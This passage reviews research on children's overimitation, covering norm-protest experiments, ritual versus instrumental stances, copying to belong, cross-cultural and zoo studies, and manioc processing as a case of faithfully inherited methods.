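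Scoring also varies. Many studies record only whether a child performed each useless step, so a child who taps a box once gets the same score as one who taps it five times, even if the adult tapped three times. Many of these studies also do not score the order of the steps.

Some children press a button or pull a lever without seeing anyone do it, so researchers need a group that saw no demonstration. Marsh and colleagues' 2014 experiment had no such group, although few children would stroke a box lid twice unprompted. In one comparison by Schleihauf and colleagues, children performed significantly more useless steps in one condition than in another. This difference would have looked like overimitation without a no-demonstration group, but the children who performed more useless steps did no more of them than that group did.

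## Experiments on norms, conventions, rituals and belonging

Children who copy a step they call silly must have some reason other than believing it works. They may think that how the action is done is part of what they are learning. A footballer who carries the ball over the line by hand has not scored a goal. Similarly, if opening a jar properly includes tapping the lid twice, a child who skips the taps has opened the jar, but not properly. Alternatively, children may copy someone because they want to be like her or want her to like them. Either motive would make children copy useless steps, but only children who think there is a proper way should mind when someone else leaves a step out.

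### Treating the manner as the point

When the result of an action does not explain a movement, people often infer that the movement is the point. Hoehl and colleagues describe a 2009 study in which an adult moved a toy animal into a house in a particular style. Children copied the style more often if they already knew that the house was the animal's home, presumably because the style was then the only new thing the adult showed them. Adults reason similarly about a moving cartoon figure, according to *15‐Month‐Olds’ Understanding of Imitation in Social and Instrumental Contexts* (Yasuda, Li and colleagues, 2025). They may think the figure is dancing if there are no objects around, but if the same movements take it past obstacles to some objects, they think it is collecting the objects.

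Kenward, Karlsson and Persson were the first to apply this idea to overimitation. Because the children in their 2011 study could rarely justify the useless step, they concluded that the children had learned that it ought to be done, but not whether it was a rule of the game or a practical requirement. However, a child who copied without thinking, or only to please the adult, might also be unable to give a reason. Children's reactions when someone else omits the step are more informative.

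### Protests against a puppet

Keupp, Behne and Rakoczy (2013), in *Why do children overimitate?*, tested 95 German children aged three and five with three games. In one, the player lifted barriers so that a marble rolled down a slope and rang a bell. The experimenter added a useless step, turning a clock hand on a separate box, before the useful one. Half of the children first saw how to ring the bell. The experimenter then said she would show them something else, announced that she was going to "dax", and performed both steps. With the other children, she performed the same steps but said she was going to ring the bell.

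Each child took a turn while the experimenter looked away. A puppet then played twice, once with the useless step and once without it, and succeeded both times. Finally, the child had another turn.

Before seeing the puppet play, every child copied the useless step in at least one game. Afterwards, all but one still did, although the overall rate of copying fell. About half of the children protested at least once when the puppet left the step out, and they did so clearly on 29% of those turns. They hardly ever objected when the puppet included it. In 84% of the clear protests, children used words such as "must".

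Some children objected even after the bell had rung. Their objections are hard to explain if they thought that turning the clock hand made the bell ring, because they had just seen it ring without that step. A wish to be like the experimenter does not explain their objections either, unless they also thought the puppet should be like her.

Children protested more when the experimenter had called the activity "daxing", but the difference was small. These children had also seen the bell ring beforehand, which could also explain the difference. Keupp and colleagues did not test the effects of the name and the bell separately. The children's own copying did not differ significantly between the groups, perhaps because nearly all of them copied so much that there was little room for a difference.

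After each of the puppet's turns, the experimenter asked whether it had played correctly. Five-year-olds called the short version wrong and the long version right more often than chance, whichever description they had heard. Three-year-olds did not, and mostly answered "correct" to both. Some of them had protested spontaneously, so they may have had trouble with the question itself.

The procedure probably encouraged protest. The puppet had made deliberate mistakes in a warm-up so that children would get used to correcting it, and the experimenter's question implied there was a correct way to play. *Young children's protest* (Brandl, Esken and colleagues, 2015) examines what this method can show about children's early understanding of norms. A child may protest because the puppet broke a rule, or only because it did something unexpected. Children's frequent use of "must" suggests they were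 objecting to a broken rule, but they also say "must" about practical requirements.

A later experiment by Keupp's group suggests that children weigh such rules against other considerations. Hoehl and colleagues report that children copied a useless step less often when it destroyed something valuable belonging to the experimenter, and that they criticised a puppet less for leaving the step out. The children still copied the destructive step more often when the experimenter had presented the activity as a convention.

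Children in Keupp's experiment turned the clock hand even though it was on a detached part, like the useless mechanism that children ignored in the Igloo experiment. They may have turned it because the experimenter stayed in the room and had not warned them against silly actions.

### Conventional wording and ritual actions

Cristine Legare, Patricia Herrmann and their colleagues distinguish two ways of interpreting an action. People who take an instrumental stance look for a physical reason for each step, while those who take a ritual stance look for a reason in a group's customs. According to this account, people are more likely to take the ritual stance when an action is repetitive, when everyone does it the same way, or when it has no apparent physical purpose.

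An adult can present the same actions as a custom or as a way of getting a result. In a 2013 study by Herrmann, Legare and colleagues, children copied more faithfully when the adult presented the actions as a custom. Rizvanović, Király and Sebanz (2025) report in *Effects of Joint Action Observation on Children’s Imitation* that three- to six-year-olds also copied more faithfully after two people had performed the actions side by side than after one person had performed them twice or two people had taken turns.

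In 2015, Legare, Wen and colleagues found that children copied actions more faithfully when wording or non-verbal cues suggested a convention. Neuroscience News' *Selective Imitation Makes For Precocious Social Learners* reports that the wording was tested with 211 children aged four to six, and the non-verbal cue with 57 aged four and five. The non-verbal cue was whether the objects ended up where they had started. If they did, the actions cannot have been meant to move them anywhere, so an observer may look for a conventional reason.

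Telling a child that people always do something a certain way is close to telling the child to do it that way, so the child may obey without understanding the action any differently. Changing the end state avoids this problem, but when an action has no result, the child has only the movements to copy.

In a 2015 study, Mark Nielsen and his colleagues had the demonstrator perform the useless actions after reaching the goal. In a 2018 study, they left out the goal altogether. Hoehl and colleagues report that children copied the useless actions at high rates in both studies. The 2015 result is more informative because the children could have reached the goal and stopped there. They can hardly have thought that the later actions helped to achieve it, but they could have copied them either to follow a convention or to be like the demonstrator.

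Rizvanović and colleagues expected children to copy useless steps more after seeing two people work together, because acting jointly might make the steps look like a shared convention. They tested 101 children aged three to six in Vienna and Budapest with a large wooden box. The useless step was touching the front of the box with a T-shaped stick. Of the children who had watched one person, 58% copied this step, compared with 49% of those who had watched two, not a significant difference. Whether demonstrating the step required coordination, either between one person's two hands or between two people, also made no difference.

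That result is weak evidence against the idea, because the joint demonstrations were not very sociable. The two adults avoided looking at each other, and only one of them took out the object at the end. Children who had watched two people also had to act with a partner, who waited for them to begin the useless step. Rizvanović and colleagues suspect that some children interpreted the partner's waiting as hesitation. The study also had no control group that saw no demonstration.

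If children copy useless steps because they see them as conventions, they might also pass them on as conventions. Stengelin, Schleihauf and Seidl (2022) found subtle links between how much children overimitate and how they transmit and modify conventional information.

### Goals within goals

In 2018, the three researchers who ran the "daxing" experiment argued that overimitation needs no special explanation, because people always understand actions in terms of goals within larger goals. Someone who presses the switch on a kettle is moving a thumb, boiling water, making tea and making breakfast. An observer can describe the action at any of these levels, and what counts as copying it depends on which level the observer thinks matters most.

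The steps of an action can serve the larger goal in two ways. Some steps cause the result and can be replaced by others with the same effect, such as boiling water on a stove instead of in a kettle. Other steps are part of the activity itself, as kicking or heading the ball usually is in scoring a goal, and replacing them changes the activity. On this view, doing something a particular way can also be a goal. A child who thinks the woman with the jar is only getting an olive can leave out the taps, but one who thinks she is performing a tapping-and-opening routine needs to include them and will expect other people to do the same.

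This proposal explains how a child can know that a step has no physical effect and still consider it necessary. It also makes imitation harder to distinguish from goal emulation, because if the demonstrator's goal includes a particular manner of acting, a learner who infers and adopts that goal will copy the manner. Király and colleagues came to a similar conclusion about infants who touch a lamp with their heads after lighting it by hand.

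The proposal's weakness is that it can explain almost any result. If a child copies the useless step, it implies that the child saw the step as part of the activity, and if the child omits it, that the child thought only the result mattered. Researchers therefore need some sign other than copying of how the child understood the activity. Protest is one such sign, but in the "daxing" experiment protest varied with the description of the game while copying did not. Keupp and colleagues suggested that the children who heard about ringing bells had copied the useless step as a personal mannerism, much as a fan might copy a footballer's dance after a goal. This is plausible, but it means that children may copy a useless step without considering it obligatory.

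### Copying to belong

Harriet Over and Malinda Carpenter argued in 2012 that how closely children copy depends on what they want from the situation. A child who mainly wants to learn how to get a toy can leave out useless steps, but one who mainly wants to get on with the demonstrator, or feels pressure to conform, has a reason to include them. Many children probably want both to learn and to get on with the demonstrator.

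In a 2011 experiment by Nielsen and Blank, four- and five-year-olds watched two adults get a reward out of a container, one with useless steps and one without. One adult then left, and the other handed the children the container. Hoehl and colleagues report that the children performed the useless steps if the adult who had demonstrated them stayed, and omitted them if she had left. The children knew the short method in both cases, so ignorance of it cannot explain the difference. They may have wanted to be like the adult who stayed, but they may also have thought that she was asking them to use her method when she handed over the container.

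A 2012 study by Nielsen and colleagues suggests that the original demonstrator's presence does not always matter. Four-year-olds watched one adult teach another a method with useless steps, and they copied those steps regardless of which adult stayed with them. But both adults may have seemed equally committed to the method, since one had taught it and the other had learned it.

Other studies suggest that children want the demonstrator to see them copying. *I wanna be like you* (2025) describes an experiment in which a barrier stood between five-year-olds and the experimenter they were copying. The children often performed the action above the barrier where she could see it, even though this made their copying less accurate. In Gellén and Buttelmann's study, toddlers who copied regardless of the demonstrator's constraints tended to look at her during or just after the action. They might have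 been showing her that they were like her or checking that they had done it correctly.

If children copy in order to belong, feeling excluded should make them copy more closely. Five- and six-year-olds did so in a 2016 study after members of their own group rejected them. But in a 2025 study, younger preschoolers copied more useless steps after being left out of a ball-tossing game, while older ones copied more after being included. Autistic children, some of whom have difficulty with social interaction, copy fewer useless steps than other children in some studies and about as many in others.

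A wish to belong also does not explain why children correct a puppet that doesn't use the demonstrator's method. The simplest additional assumption is that they think everyone ought to use that method, which means they treat it as a norm. A wish to belong does not easily explain why people in a study by Whiten and colleagues copied useless steps outside the laboratory without interacting socially with the person they watched.

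### Helpful and unhelpful demonstrators

Children who copy to build a relationship should be less willing to copy someone who behaves badly. Schleihauf and Hoehl tested this prediction as part of their dual-process theory of copying. In this theory, children quickly copy a step that looks as if it might work, such as pressing a button, without considering why. They think about their reasons for copying only if the step obviously cannot work or they know another way to do the task, and social motives then become important.

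In the experiment, five-year-olds were colouring pictures with three adults when one of the adults tore up another's picture. The third comforted the victim and gave her a new picture. Then either the adult who tore the picture or the one who helped performed four useless steps before getting a marble out of a transparent box, and the child took a turn alone. The other of these two adults then showed how to get the marble without those steps, and the child took another turn alone. A separate group saw no demonstrations.

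| Who demonstrated the useless steps | Useless steps on first turn (out of 4) | Useless steps after seeing the short method |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful adult | 2.14 | 1.21 |
| Unhelpful adult | 1.61 | 0.97 |
| Nobody | 0.60 | no second turn |

The children copied the unhelpful adult's useless steps far more than the group that saw no demonstration performed them, so liking a demonstrator is evidently not necessary for copying her. The evidence that social motives became important once the children knew the short method is much weaker. At that point, only those who had learned the useless steps from the helpful adult still performed significantly more of them than the group with no demonstration. But the two groups that saw demonstrations did not differ significantly on either turn, and the gap between their averages was smaller on the second turn than on the first, when it should have grown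 if the theory were right. The experiment therefore does not establish that children prefer the helpful adult's method once they know an alternative.

Schleihauf and Hoehl suggest that the effect might have been stronger if the adults had stayed in the room. They also cite two studies of four- to eight-year-olds in which a demonstrator's earlier good or bad behaviour made little difference. In one, most children copied a member of their own group even when the group had behaved badly.

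The type of step mattered much more than the demonstrator's behaviour. Children had an estimated 56% chance of copying a useless step performed on the box, and a 10% chance of copying one that did not touch it, such as clapping. A wish to belong gives children no obvious reason to prefer pushing a lever to clapping. That wish may add to a tendency to copy steps that could plausibly work, but it does not replace it.

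### Infants

*I wanna be like you* reports an attempt to link overimitation to belonging at a younger age. Researchers in Montreal showed 73 infants aged 16 to 21 months how to open three boxes, using two useful actions and one useless one for each. The infants copied 89% of the useful actions but only 16% of the useless ones, and 41% of them copied at least one useless action. That last figure rose to 71% when the researchers also counted approximate copies and actions performed after the toy was out, so the low rate is partly due to the scoring.

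To measure the infants' preference for their own group, the researchers showed them a woman and a robot on a screen, each seeming to offer a toy. How often an infant chose the woman's toy was unrelated to how many useless actions the infant copied. But the infants chose her toy only 51% of the time, so they showed no group preference that could have been related to copying. The researchers also assumed that infants regard a person as a member of their group and a robot as an outsider. The result is therefore weak evidence against a link between copying and belonging.

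Infants of about this age do seem to see copying as a sign of a relationship between other individuals. Yasuda and colleagues showed 15-month-olds animations in which one shape repeatedly moved along the same path as a second shape rather than the different path of a third. The infants then looked longer when the first shape approached the one it had not copied, which suggests that they expected it to approach the one it had copied.

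The infants had no such expectation when the path the shape copied also led around an obstacle to an object, which changed colour when the shape touched it. They may have thought that the shape only wanted to reach the object, or they may have been unable to see social meaning in copying that involves an object. A new group of infants still had the expectation when the shape itself changed colour, so distraction by the colour change is unlikely to explain the difference.

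Yasuda and colleagues also describe a 2018 study that used the head-touch action. Infants expected two people to be friendly with each other if both had turned on a light with their heads, but not if both had done so with their arms wrapped in a blanket. This is some evidence that infants can see social meaning in actions on objects. But these experiments test what infants expect of others who copy, so they do not show why infants themselves copy.

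### Bifocal stance theory

In *Tradition and invention* (2022), Jagiello, Heyes and Whitehouse based a broader theory on the distinction between instrumental and ritual stances. According to their bifocal stance theory, people switch between the two as they learn from others and pass on what they know. People taking the instrumental stance care mainly about the result, so they are free to change the method and perhaps improve it. People taking the ritual stance copy closely because they want to do things as the group does them. Across a population, the instrumental stance encourages innovation and the ritual stance keeps traditions stable. The theory contradicts the view that faithful copying is only a side effect of learning practical skills.

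One reply is that faithful copying can also serve practical ends, as when a method is causally opaque. Even some copying that looks like ritual has a practical aim. Hoehl and colleagues give the example of the cargo cults of Melanesia, whose members built wooden planes and radio stations and drilled with wooden bayonets. They were copying Europeans whose activities they associated with the arrival of goods, and hoped their ancestors would send them goods too.

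How closely someone copies is therefore not enough to identify their stance. A better test is whether they keep a step after learning that it has no effect. Someone who copied it for practical reasons should leave it out, while someone who regards it as a convention should keep it and may object when others don't. Many children in the "daxing" experiment kept the step, and about half objected at least once when the puppet left it out. But children copied the step less often overall after the puppet's turns, so practical reasons may also have played a part.

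## Studies across cultures and outside the laboratory

If children copy useless steps to follow their group's way of doing things, how much they copy may depend on the group. Most research on overimitation has tested children in Western countries, where adults often teach children how to use objects. The tests are usually playful sessions with a friendly researcher. It is therefore unclear whether overimitation is something all humans do or a habit that a Western upbringing or the tests encourage.

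### Brisbane and the Kalahari

Nielsen and Tomaselli (2010), in *Overimitation in Kalahari Bushman children and the origins of human cultural cognition*, expected children to overimitate less if adults rarely taught them directly. A Bushman boy, for example, learns to use a bow by watching his father hunt and then practising. Outsiders often call these communities San, but the people in the study call themselves Bushmen. The researchers tested 16 children from remote settlements in South Africa and Botswana and 16 from Brisbane, all aged two to six. Half of the children watched an adult open three boxes. For each box, the adult first did something useless, such as moving a stick in circles on the lid, and then opened the box with the stick, although using a hand would have been easier.

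On average, the Kalahari children copied the useless action on 2.88 of the three boxes, and the Brisbane children on 2.50. Children who saw no demonstration performed it on an average of 0.13 boxes. However, the boxes were opaque, so this was not overimitation by Hoehl and colleagues' definition.

A second experiment partly answers this objection. It tested 62 Bushman children aged two to 13 in Platfontein, a settlement near Kimberley, South Africa. Twenty-eight explored the boxes before seeing a demonstration, and ten of these worked out how to open all three by hand. After the demonstrations, all ten copied the useless action and used the tool on every box. Copying increased slightly with age, as it does in many Western studies.

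In *Where Culture Takes Hold* (2014), Nielsen, Mushin and colleagues reported high rates of overimitation among three- to six-year-olds in urban Australia, Bushman communities and Aboriginal Australian communities. The children also applied what they had learned with one object to another.

### The Aka and the Ngandu

Berl and Hewlett (2015), in *Cultural Variation in the Use of Overimitation by the Aka and Ngandu*, objected that none of these communities still lived mainly by hunting and gathering, and that all had access to schools. They tested the Aka, who forage in the forests of the Central African Republic, and their farming neighbours, the Ngandu. None of the Aka participants had attended school, while the Ngandu had had a primary school for at least 40 years.

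The participants were 28 Aka children and 29 Ngandu children, all aged four to seven, and 14 Aka adults. About two-thirds of each group watched a man from their own community get a piece of bubble gum out of a transparent box like Horner and Whiten's. He tapped both sides of the box, slid open a door on top and tapped the barrier beneath it, none of which helped. He then opened the front door and took out the gum.

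Berl and Hewlett classed participants as imitators if they copied at least one useless step, and as emulators if they got the gum from the box without copying any. Among participants who got the gum, 60% of Aka children were emulators, compared with 15% of Ngandu children and 11% of Aka adults. In earlier British studies with a similar box, at least half of toddlers emulated, but none of the three- and five-year-olds did.

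The figure for Aka children is nine out of only 15, with a 95% confidence interval of 32% to 84%. They copied significantly fewer useless steps than Aka adults but did not differ significantly from Ngandu children. The classification could also overstate emulation, because it includes any child who ignored the demonstration and worked out the box alone. Still, the difference from British children of the same age is large. Since Aka adults did copy, this suggests that overimitation may develop later among the Aka.

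Berl and Hewlett offer several explanations. The Aka value equality and personal autonomy, so children may not feel they should do things an adult's way. The workings of the objects Aka children use may also be easier to see than those of Western toys. Berl and Hewlett think the most powerful explanation may be that schooling, and parents who teach as their own schools did, change how children learn. But the Aka adults had not been to school either, and nearly all of them copied. Schooling therefore can't be necessary for overimitation, although it might make overimitation appear earlier.

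### Other comparisons

Children outside the West sometimes copy more than Western children. Hoehl and colleagues describe a 2016 study by Clegg and Legare that compared children in the United States and the Pacific island nation of Vanuatu. When an adult presented a task as a way to get a result, the children in Vanuatu copied more useless steps than the American children. When the adult presented it as a convention, both groups copied at high rates. Parents in Vanuatu were more likely to regard conforming as intelligent and good behaviour, which may help to explain the difference.

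Researchers have also compared urban German children with children of the Hai||om, a Namibian people who until recently lived as hunter-gatherers. They used tasks that required little attention or memory, because such demands might have caused conflicting results in other studies. Similar proportions of the two groups overimitated at least once, but the German children who did so overimitated more persistently across tasks. Culture may therefore affect how consistently children overimitate more than whether they do it. *How Do Hunter-Gatherer Children Learn Subsistence Skills?*, a review of research on foraging societies, describes the evidence on overimitation as mixed.

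### Boys and girls in France and Serbia

Frick, Clément and Gruber (2017), in *Evidence for a sex effect during overimitation*, tested 208 children aged 5 to 12 in a French city and in rural Serbia. The children had to lift a small bucket out of a deep jar using a pipe cleaner or a piece of string. Sixty-seven succeeded within a minute by bending the pipe cleaner into a hook. Of the rest, 80 watched an adult wrap the string around the jar, which was useless, and then make a hook without using the string. The other 61 saw only the hook being made.

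Only 22 of the 80 children (28%) copied the wrapping, with no significant difference between the countries. But 17 of the 38 boys (45%) copied it, compared with five of the 42 girls (12%), and boys copied more in both countries. Frick and colleagues had not predicted this sex difference. Their review of earlier studies found no clear difference, although most of those studies did not report whether they had tested for one.

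The researchers suggest that boys pay more attention to objects that might serve as tools, and so were more likely to use the string. Only one of the 61 children who saw just the hook touched the string, so the string alone was evidently not very tempting. Seeing an adult use it might have interested boys more than girls. But the result was unexpected and came from one unusual task, so it needs to be replicated before anyone treats it as a general difference between boys and girls.

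The low overall rate may be more informative. These children had just failed to get the reward, and the adult used a separate object for the useless step. Frick and colleagues think both features helped the children concentrate on the hook. About 60% of the overimitation studies they reviewed used Horner and Whiten's box, which involves one tool for both the useful and the useless steps.

### Is copying costly?

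In most experiments, a child who copies a useless step loses only a few seconds. In *The cost–benefit trade-off in young children's overimitation behaviour*, Nielsen, Grant and Tomaselli (2022) designed a box that made children lose more by copying. They recruited 108 Australian and South African Bushman children and analysed results from 87, aged three to six, after excluding the others, mainly for shyness.

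The box had two compartments with a sliding rod across their lids. Pushing the rod one way locked one compartment and freed the other. In one condition, an adult tapped a cube on a lid three times, used a stick to push the cube against the rod, and opened the free compartment. The adult then reset the rod and put one toy in that compartment and two in the other. A child who copied the adult would get one toy, but pushing the rod the other way would give the child two. Each child had two turns, so a child who copied exactly both times would get two toys out of a possible four.

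In both communities, children who saw the taps copied them at about the demonstrated rate. They retrieved an average of 2.22 toys, compared with 1.64 for children who saw no demonstration. A third group saw the adult push the rod without tapping first. The paper also gives this group's average as 2.22, but the group's averages in the two communities are 2.08 and 1.88, so at least one of these figures must be wrong. The differences between the three groups were not significant.

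Nielsen and colleagues conclude that overimitation did not disadvantage children in the way researchers often assume. They also acknowledge another interpretation, that children who had seen how the rod worked should have been able to get all four toys. Children lost no toys by copying compared with exploring alone, but they lost nearly half the toys they could have had by using what they had seen to reach the fuller compartment. This loss came from pushing the rod in the demonstrated direction, which was a useful step, rather than from the taps. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether children would give up toys to perform a useless step.

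### Why comparisons between cultures are difficult

Small samples make it hard to establish either a difference or a similarity. In Nielsen and Tomaselli's first experiment, only 16 children saw a demonstration. The Kalahari children's average score was 0.64 standard deviations higher than the Brisbane children's. That difference would be fairly large if it were real, but it was not statistically significant. Many children also copied on every box, which left little room for one group to score higher. The study therefore shows that both groups copied a great deal, but it does not establish that they copied equally.

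Children may respond differently when an outsider demonstrates a task. In Platfontein, half of the children watched a visitor and half watched a member of their community, and the two groups copied almost equally. But when Berl and Hewlett first trained a Ngandu man to demonstrate to Aka children, many declined to take part out of deference to him, and the researchers had to find an Aka demonstrator. If they had tested only the children willing to work with him, they might have measured how children respond to a high-status outsider instead of how they usually learn.

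Unfamiliar equipment can also create differences that have little to do with copying. In the experiment with the sliding rod, no Bushman child used the stick without a demonstration, while Australian children used it on nearly half of their turns. This may have been chance, as Nielsen and colleagues warn, or the Australians may have had more experience with similar objects. In Berl and Hewlett's study, only 13 of the 22 people who received the box without a demonstration engaged with it. Four of the 13 were Aka children, too few to show how often Aka children would perform the useless steps unprompted.

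A single community can't represent all hunter-gatherers, let alone everyone outside the West. Nielsen and Tomaselli suggested that overimitation may be a universal human trait. Evidence since then supports a more limited claim, that people overimitate in every society where researchers have looked for it, but at different ages and to different extents.

### Visitors to Edinburgh Zoo

To test whether people overimitate when they don't know anyone is studying them, Whiten and colleagues put a transparent puzzle box like Horner and Whiten's among the games in a public area of Edinburgh Zoo. When a visitor came to the neighbouring game, a researcher posing as another visitor began using the box. She removed the bolts and poked a rod into the useless top hole, then took a note out through the front door, laughed as she read it, put everything back and walked away, while another researcher watched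 discreetly.

Of the 100 visitors who saw this and then got the note themselves, 84 performed at least part of the useless sequence, compared with 18 of 121 visitors who had not seen it. The rates did not differ significantly between children aged 4 to 9, children aged 10 to 15, and adults. Some visitors had seen the researcher push the bolts out, and others had seen the researcher drag them out. Of the 84 who removed the bolts, 78 used the method they had seen.

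These visitors had seen one stranger use the box once, without any teaching. Whiten and colleagues therefore think that most copied because they assumed the steps were useful, not because they felt pressure or saw a convention. That is plausible, but the setting was still playful even without an obvious experimenter, so a visitor might have taken the stranger's actions for the rules of a game.

The researchers included only visitors who got the note and left out anyone who fiddled with the bolts and gave up. The groups were also not strictly random, because some people joined the comparison group when they started playing before the demonstration could begin. Neither problem seems large enough to explain a difference between 84% and 15%.

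### After the test is over

Children may copy more in front of others than alone. McGuigan and Robertson (2015), in *The influence of peers on the tendency of 3- and 4-year-old children*, had children watch two others of their own age get a reward from a puzzle box. The children used an efficient method until they saw additional children perform useless actions, and then they switched to the inefficient method. On a final turn in private, after the experiment was supposedly over, they left out the useless actions. McGuigan and Robertson concluded that the children had been conforming to the group.

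The children in Lyons, Young and Keil's experiment mostly kept copying after they thought the test had finished, but neither they nor most of the zoo visitors had seen an efficient method. The ten Platfontein children who had opened every box by hand knew a shorter method, but they copied while the demonstrator sat across the desk. Learners may be most likely to drop useless steps when they know a shorter method and nobody is watching.

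Rates outside the laboratory are therefore not always lower than rates in it. The table gives rates after a demonstration, but the studies did not all measure copying the same way.

| Learners | Task | Useless copying |
|---|---|---|
| Brisbane children | Three opaque boxes | On 83% of boxes |
| Kalahari children | Three opaque boxes | On 96% of boxes |
| Aka children who got the reward | Transparent box | 40% of children |
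| Ngandu children who got the reward | Transparent box | 85% of children |
| French and Serbian children | Bucket in a jar | 28% of children |
| Zoo visitors who got the note | Transparent box | 84% of visitors |

The zoo rate is higher than the 62% of British schoolchildren who copied at least one useless movement in Marsh, Ropar and Hamilton's 2014 experiment, even though the zoo visitors were under less pressure to copy. But the tasks differed, and sliding out a bolt looks more useful than tapping a lid. Hoehl and colleagues still suspect that most experiments overestimate how much children overimitate in daily life. In experiments, children may copy every step to show they were paying attention, or because they think such an odd demonstration must be a hint about what the adult wants. To measure how much this matters, researchers would need to use the same task in both settings, with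 and without an obvious experimenter.

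## Copying across generations when nobody knows why a method works

A child who taps a transparent box wastes a few seconds on a step that the experimenter knows is useless. Someone learning a traditional craft has a harder problem, because there may be nobody who knows which steps are useless. Chimpanzees faced a small version of this problem with Horner and Whiten's opaque box, and they copied more with it than with the transparent one. Some researchers argue that copying every step is the best response, and that people overimitate because this strategy served their ancestors well.

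### Manioc

The best-known example is manioc, or cassava, a starchy root that is a staple for many people in the tropics. Joseph Henrich, who studies the evolution of human culture, discusses it in *The Secret of Our Success*, and University of Notre Dame's *How should people approach traditions?* reprints long passages from the book. "Bitter" varieties contain compounds that release cyanide. The Tukanoans of the Colombian Amazon grow mainly these varieties, although safer ones are available. Wilson and Dufour (2002), in *Why "Bitter" Cassava?*, start from the assumption that they do so partly because bitter manioc yields more.

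Tukanoan women scrape and grate the roots, then wash the pulp to separate the liquid, starch and fibre. They boil the liquid to make a drink, but leave the starch and fibre for two more days before baking them. The work takes up about a quarter of their day.

Grating cassava matters because the root's cells keep its main toxin, linamarin, apart from an enzyme that breaks it down. *Processing techniques to reduce toxicity and antinutrients of cassava* explains that crushing the root ruptures the cells and mixes the two. The linamarin then breaks down and releases hydrogen cyanide, which escapes easily. According to *Tropical Plantains, Tubers, and Roots*, traditional fermentation removes more than 90% of the potential cyanide, and pressing out the water then removes more. Heat disables the enzyme, so crushing the roots is much less effective if they have already been boiled. *Evaluation of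 the health risks related to the presence of cyanogenic glycosides* reports that boiling, baking or frying whole roots or pieces usually leaves at least half of the cyanide.

Small doses of cyanide over several years can cause goitre, nerve damage and paralysis of the legs. Henrich imagines a Tukanoan mother who decides that the purpose of processing manioc is to remove its bitter taste. She leaves out the most laborious steps and finds that boiling is enough to remove the bitterness. Nobody feels sick, and she has more time for her children. Her family falls ill years later, too late for anyone to connect the illness with the manioc and learn from it.

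Henrich concludes that natural selection favoured people who trusted inherited practices over their own judgement. His argument builds on the work of Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson. *The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages of culture* summarises their view that people of modest intelligence can develop methods no genius could invent alone, by making and selecting small improvements over many generations. Individual intelligence drives most of this process, but it can also threaten a practice such as manioc processing, because people cannot taste cyanide in the small amounts that cause harm.

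The mother is imaginary, however, and real cooks may have better reasons to keep the steps. Mercier and Morin, in *Blind imitation or a matter of taste?*, argue that the laborious early steps have obvious benefits, since they make the manioc less bitter and prevent immediate sickness. They asked Darna Dufour, who did most of the original research, whether the remaining step, a two-day wait, affected the food. She replied that it gives the bread a sourdough taste and a texture that Tukanoans prefer, and that it takes time but no effort. Mercier and Morin concede that Tukanoans may have acquired this taste because they were already making bread that way. They suggest testing whether people from other cultures also prefer it.

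The two sides disagree about whether boiling alone removes the roots' bitterness. If it does, as Henrich says, hours of grating and washing have no benefit that a cook can taste, and Mercier and Morin have explained only the wait. If it doesn't, taste could sustain most of the method without any faith in tradition. A taste test of boiled roots would help settle this.

A reader's comment under Mercier and Morin's essay quotes a case from the physician Hans Rosling. In 1981, Rosling traced an outbreak of paralysis to cassava. The local people had always known that cassava needed three days of processing, although none had ever heard of a poisoning. After a terrible harvest, they sold all their processed cassava at high prices and came home so hungry that they ate roots straight from the fields. They had evidently followed the rule for a long time without seeing what it prevented. But they broke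 it out of hunger, so the case does not show that reasoning about a method leads people to drop steps from it.

### What a wrongly dropped step costs

Trimming a method can be dangerous even when the learner is right about most of the necessary steps. Suppose a method has ten necessary steps, and a learner who tries to shorten it wrongly drops each of them with probability 0.1. The shortened method still works with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35. If the next learner trims what is left in the same way, the probability falls to 0.12, and after a third learner it is 0.04.

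Copying everything also wastes effort on useless steps. Suppose there are five of these, every step takes one unit of effort, and a working method is worth V units. Someone who copies all 15 steps has a utility of V − 15. Someone who trims the method drops all five useless steps but keeps only nine of the ten necessary ones on average, for an expected utility of 0.35V − 9. Copying is better if V is more than about 9.2. The full method is worth performing only if V is more than 15, so whenever it is worth performing, copying is better than trimming. With the other numbers unchanged, this holds for up to 15 useless steps.

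The result changes if each necessary step contributes a tenth of the value on its own. Trimming then has an expected utility of 0.9V − 9, and copying is better only if V is more than 60.

| Value of the full method | Copying all 15 steps | Trimming, if one missing step ruins the method | Trimming, if each step adds a tenth of the value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5 | −2.0 | 9 |
| 30 | 15 | 1.5 | 18 |
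| 100 | 85 | 25.9 | 81 |

Manioc falls between these cases. Dufour's team found that the cyanide content drops at each stage, so skipping one stage doesn't necessarily undo the others. But what happens to the enzyme shows that some steps depend on earlier ones.

The calculation also assumes that the learner never notices a failure. If the method failed at once and the learner could tell which step was missing, they could restore that step and keep a shorter method that works. Trimming is therefore most dangerous when steps depend on one another and the harm appears late.

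Even careful copying does not preserve a method indefinitely. If each learner has a 0.01 probability of forgetting each step of a ten-step method, the whole method has a 0.90 probability of surviving one generation but only a 0.37 probability of surviving ten. A long tradition therefore needs some way to restore lost steps. Henrich argues that this happens because people tend to learn from the healthier and more successful members of their community, who are more likely to know the whole method.

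### Paper planes, baskets and clay

If improving a method over generations depends on copying actions faithfully, people who see only the finished products should make little progress. Christine Caldwell and Ailsa Millen tested this by simulating generations in the laboratory. *Human Teaching and Cumulative Cultural Evolution* explains that they repeatedly replaced individual members of a small group with newcomers. In their early experiments, paper planes flew farther and towers of spaghetti and modelling clay grew taller over successive attempts, even though a different person made each attempt and everyone had the same amount of time.

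Caldwell and Millen's 2009 paper, *Social Learning Mechanisms and Cumulative Cultural Evolution*, reports an experiment in which 700 people in 70 groups made paper planes. Caldwell and Millen varied whether participants could see others' actions, see the results, or receive teaching. Any one of these, including seeing only the results, was enough for the planes to improve, so improvement over generations does not always require imitation.

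A paper plane is easy to emulate because its folds show how it was made, most people have made one before, and a single throw shows how well it flies. Wasielewski (2014), in *Imitation Is Necessary for Cumulative Cultural Evolution in an Unfamiliar, Opaque Task*, had groups build weight-bearing devices from reed and clay, a less familiar task whose workings were harder to see. The results supported the view that imitation is necessary for cumulative cultural evolution in such tasks.

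In another experiment, people made baskets to carry as much rice as possible. *Cognitive requirements of cumulative culture* reports that efficiency improved as much when people could only examine earlier baskets as when they could watch one being made or be taught, although teaching produced sturdier baskets. The paper adds that working backwards from a finished object is less plausible when its construction is causally opaque.

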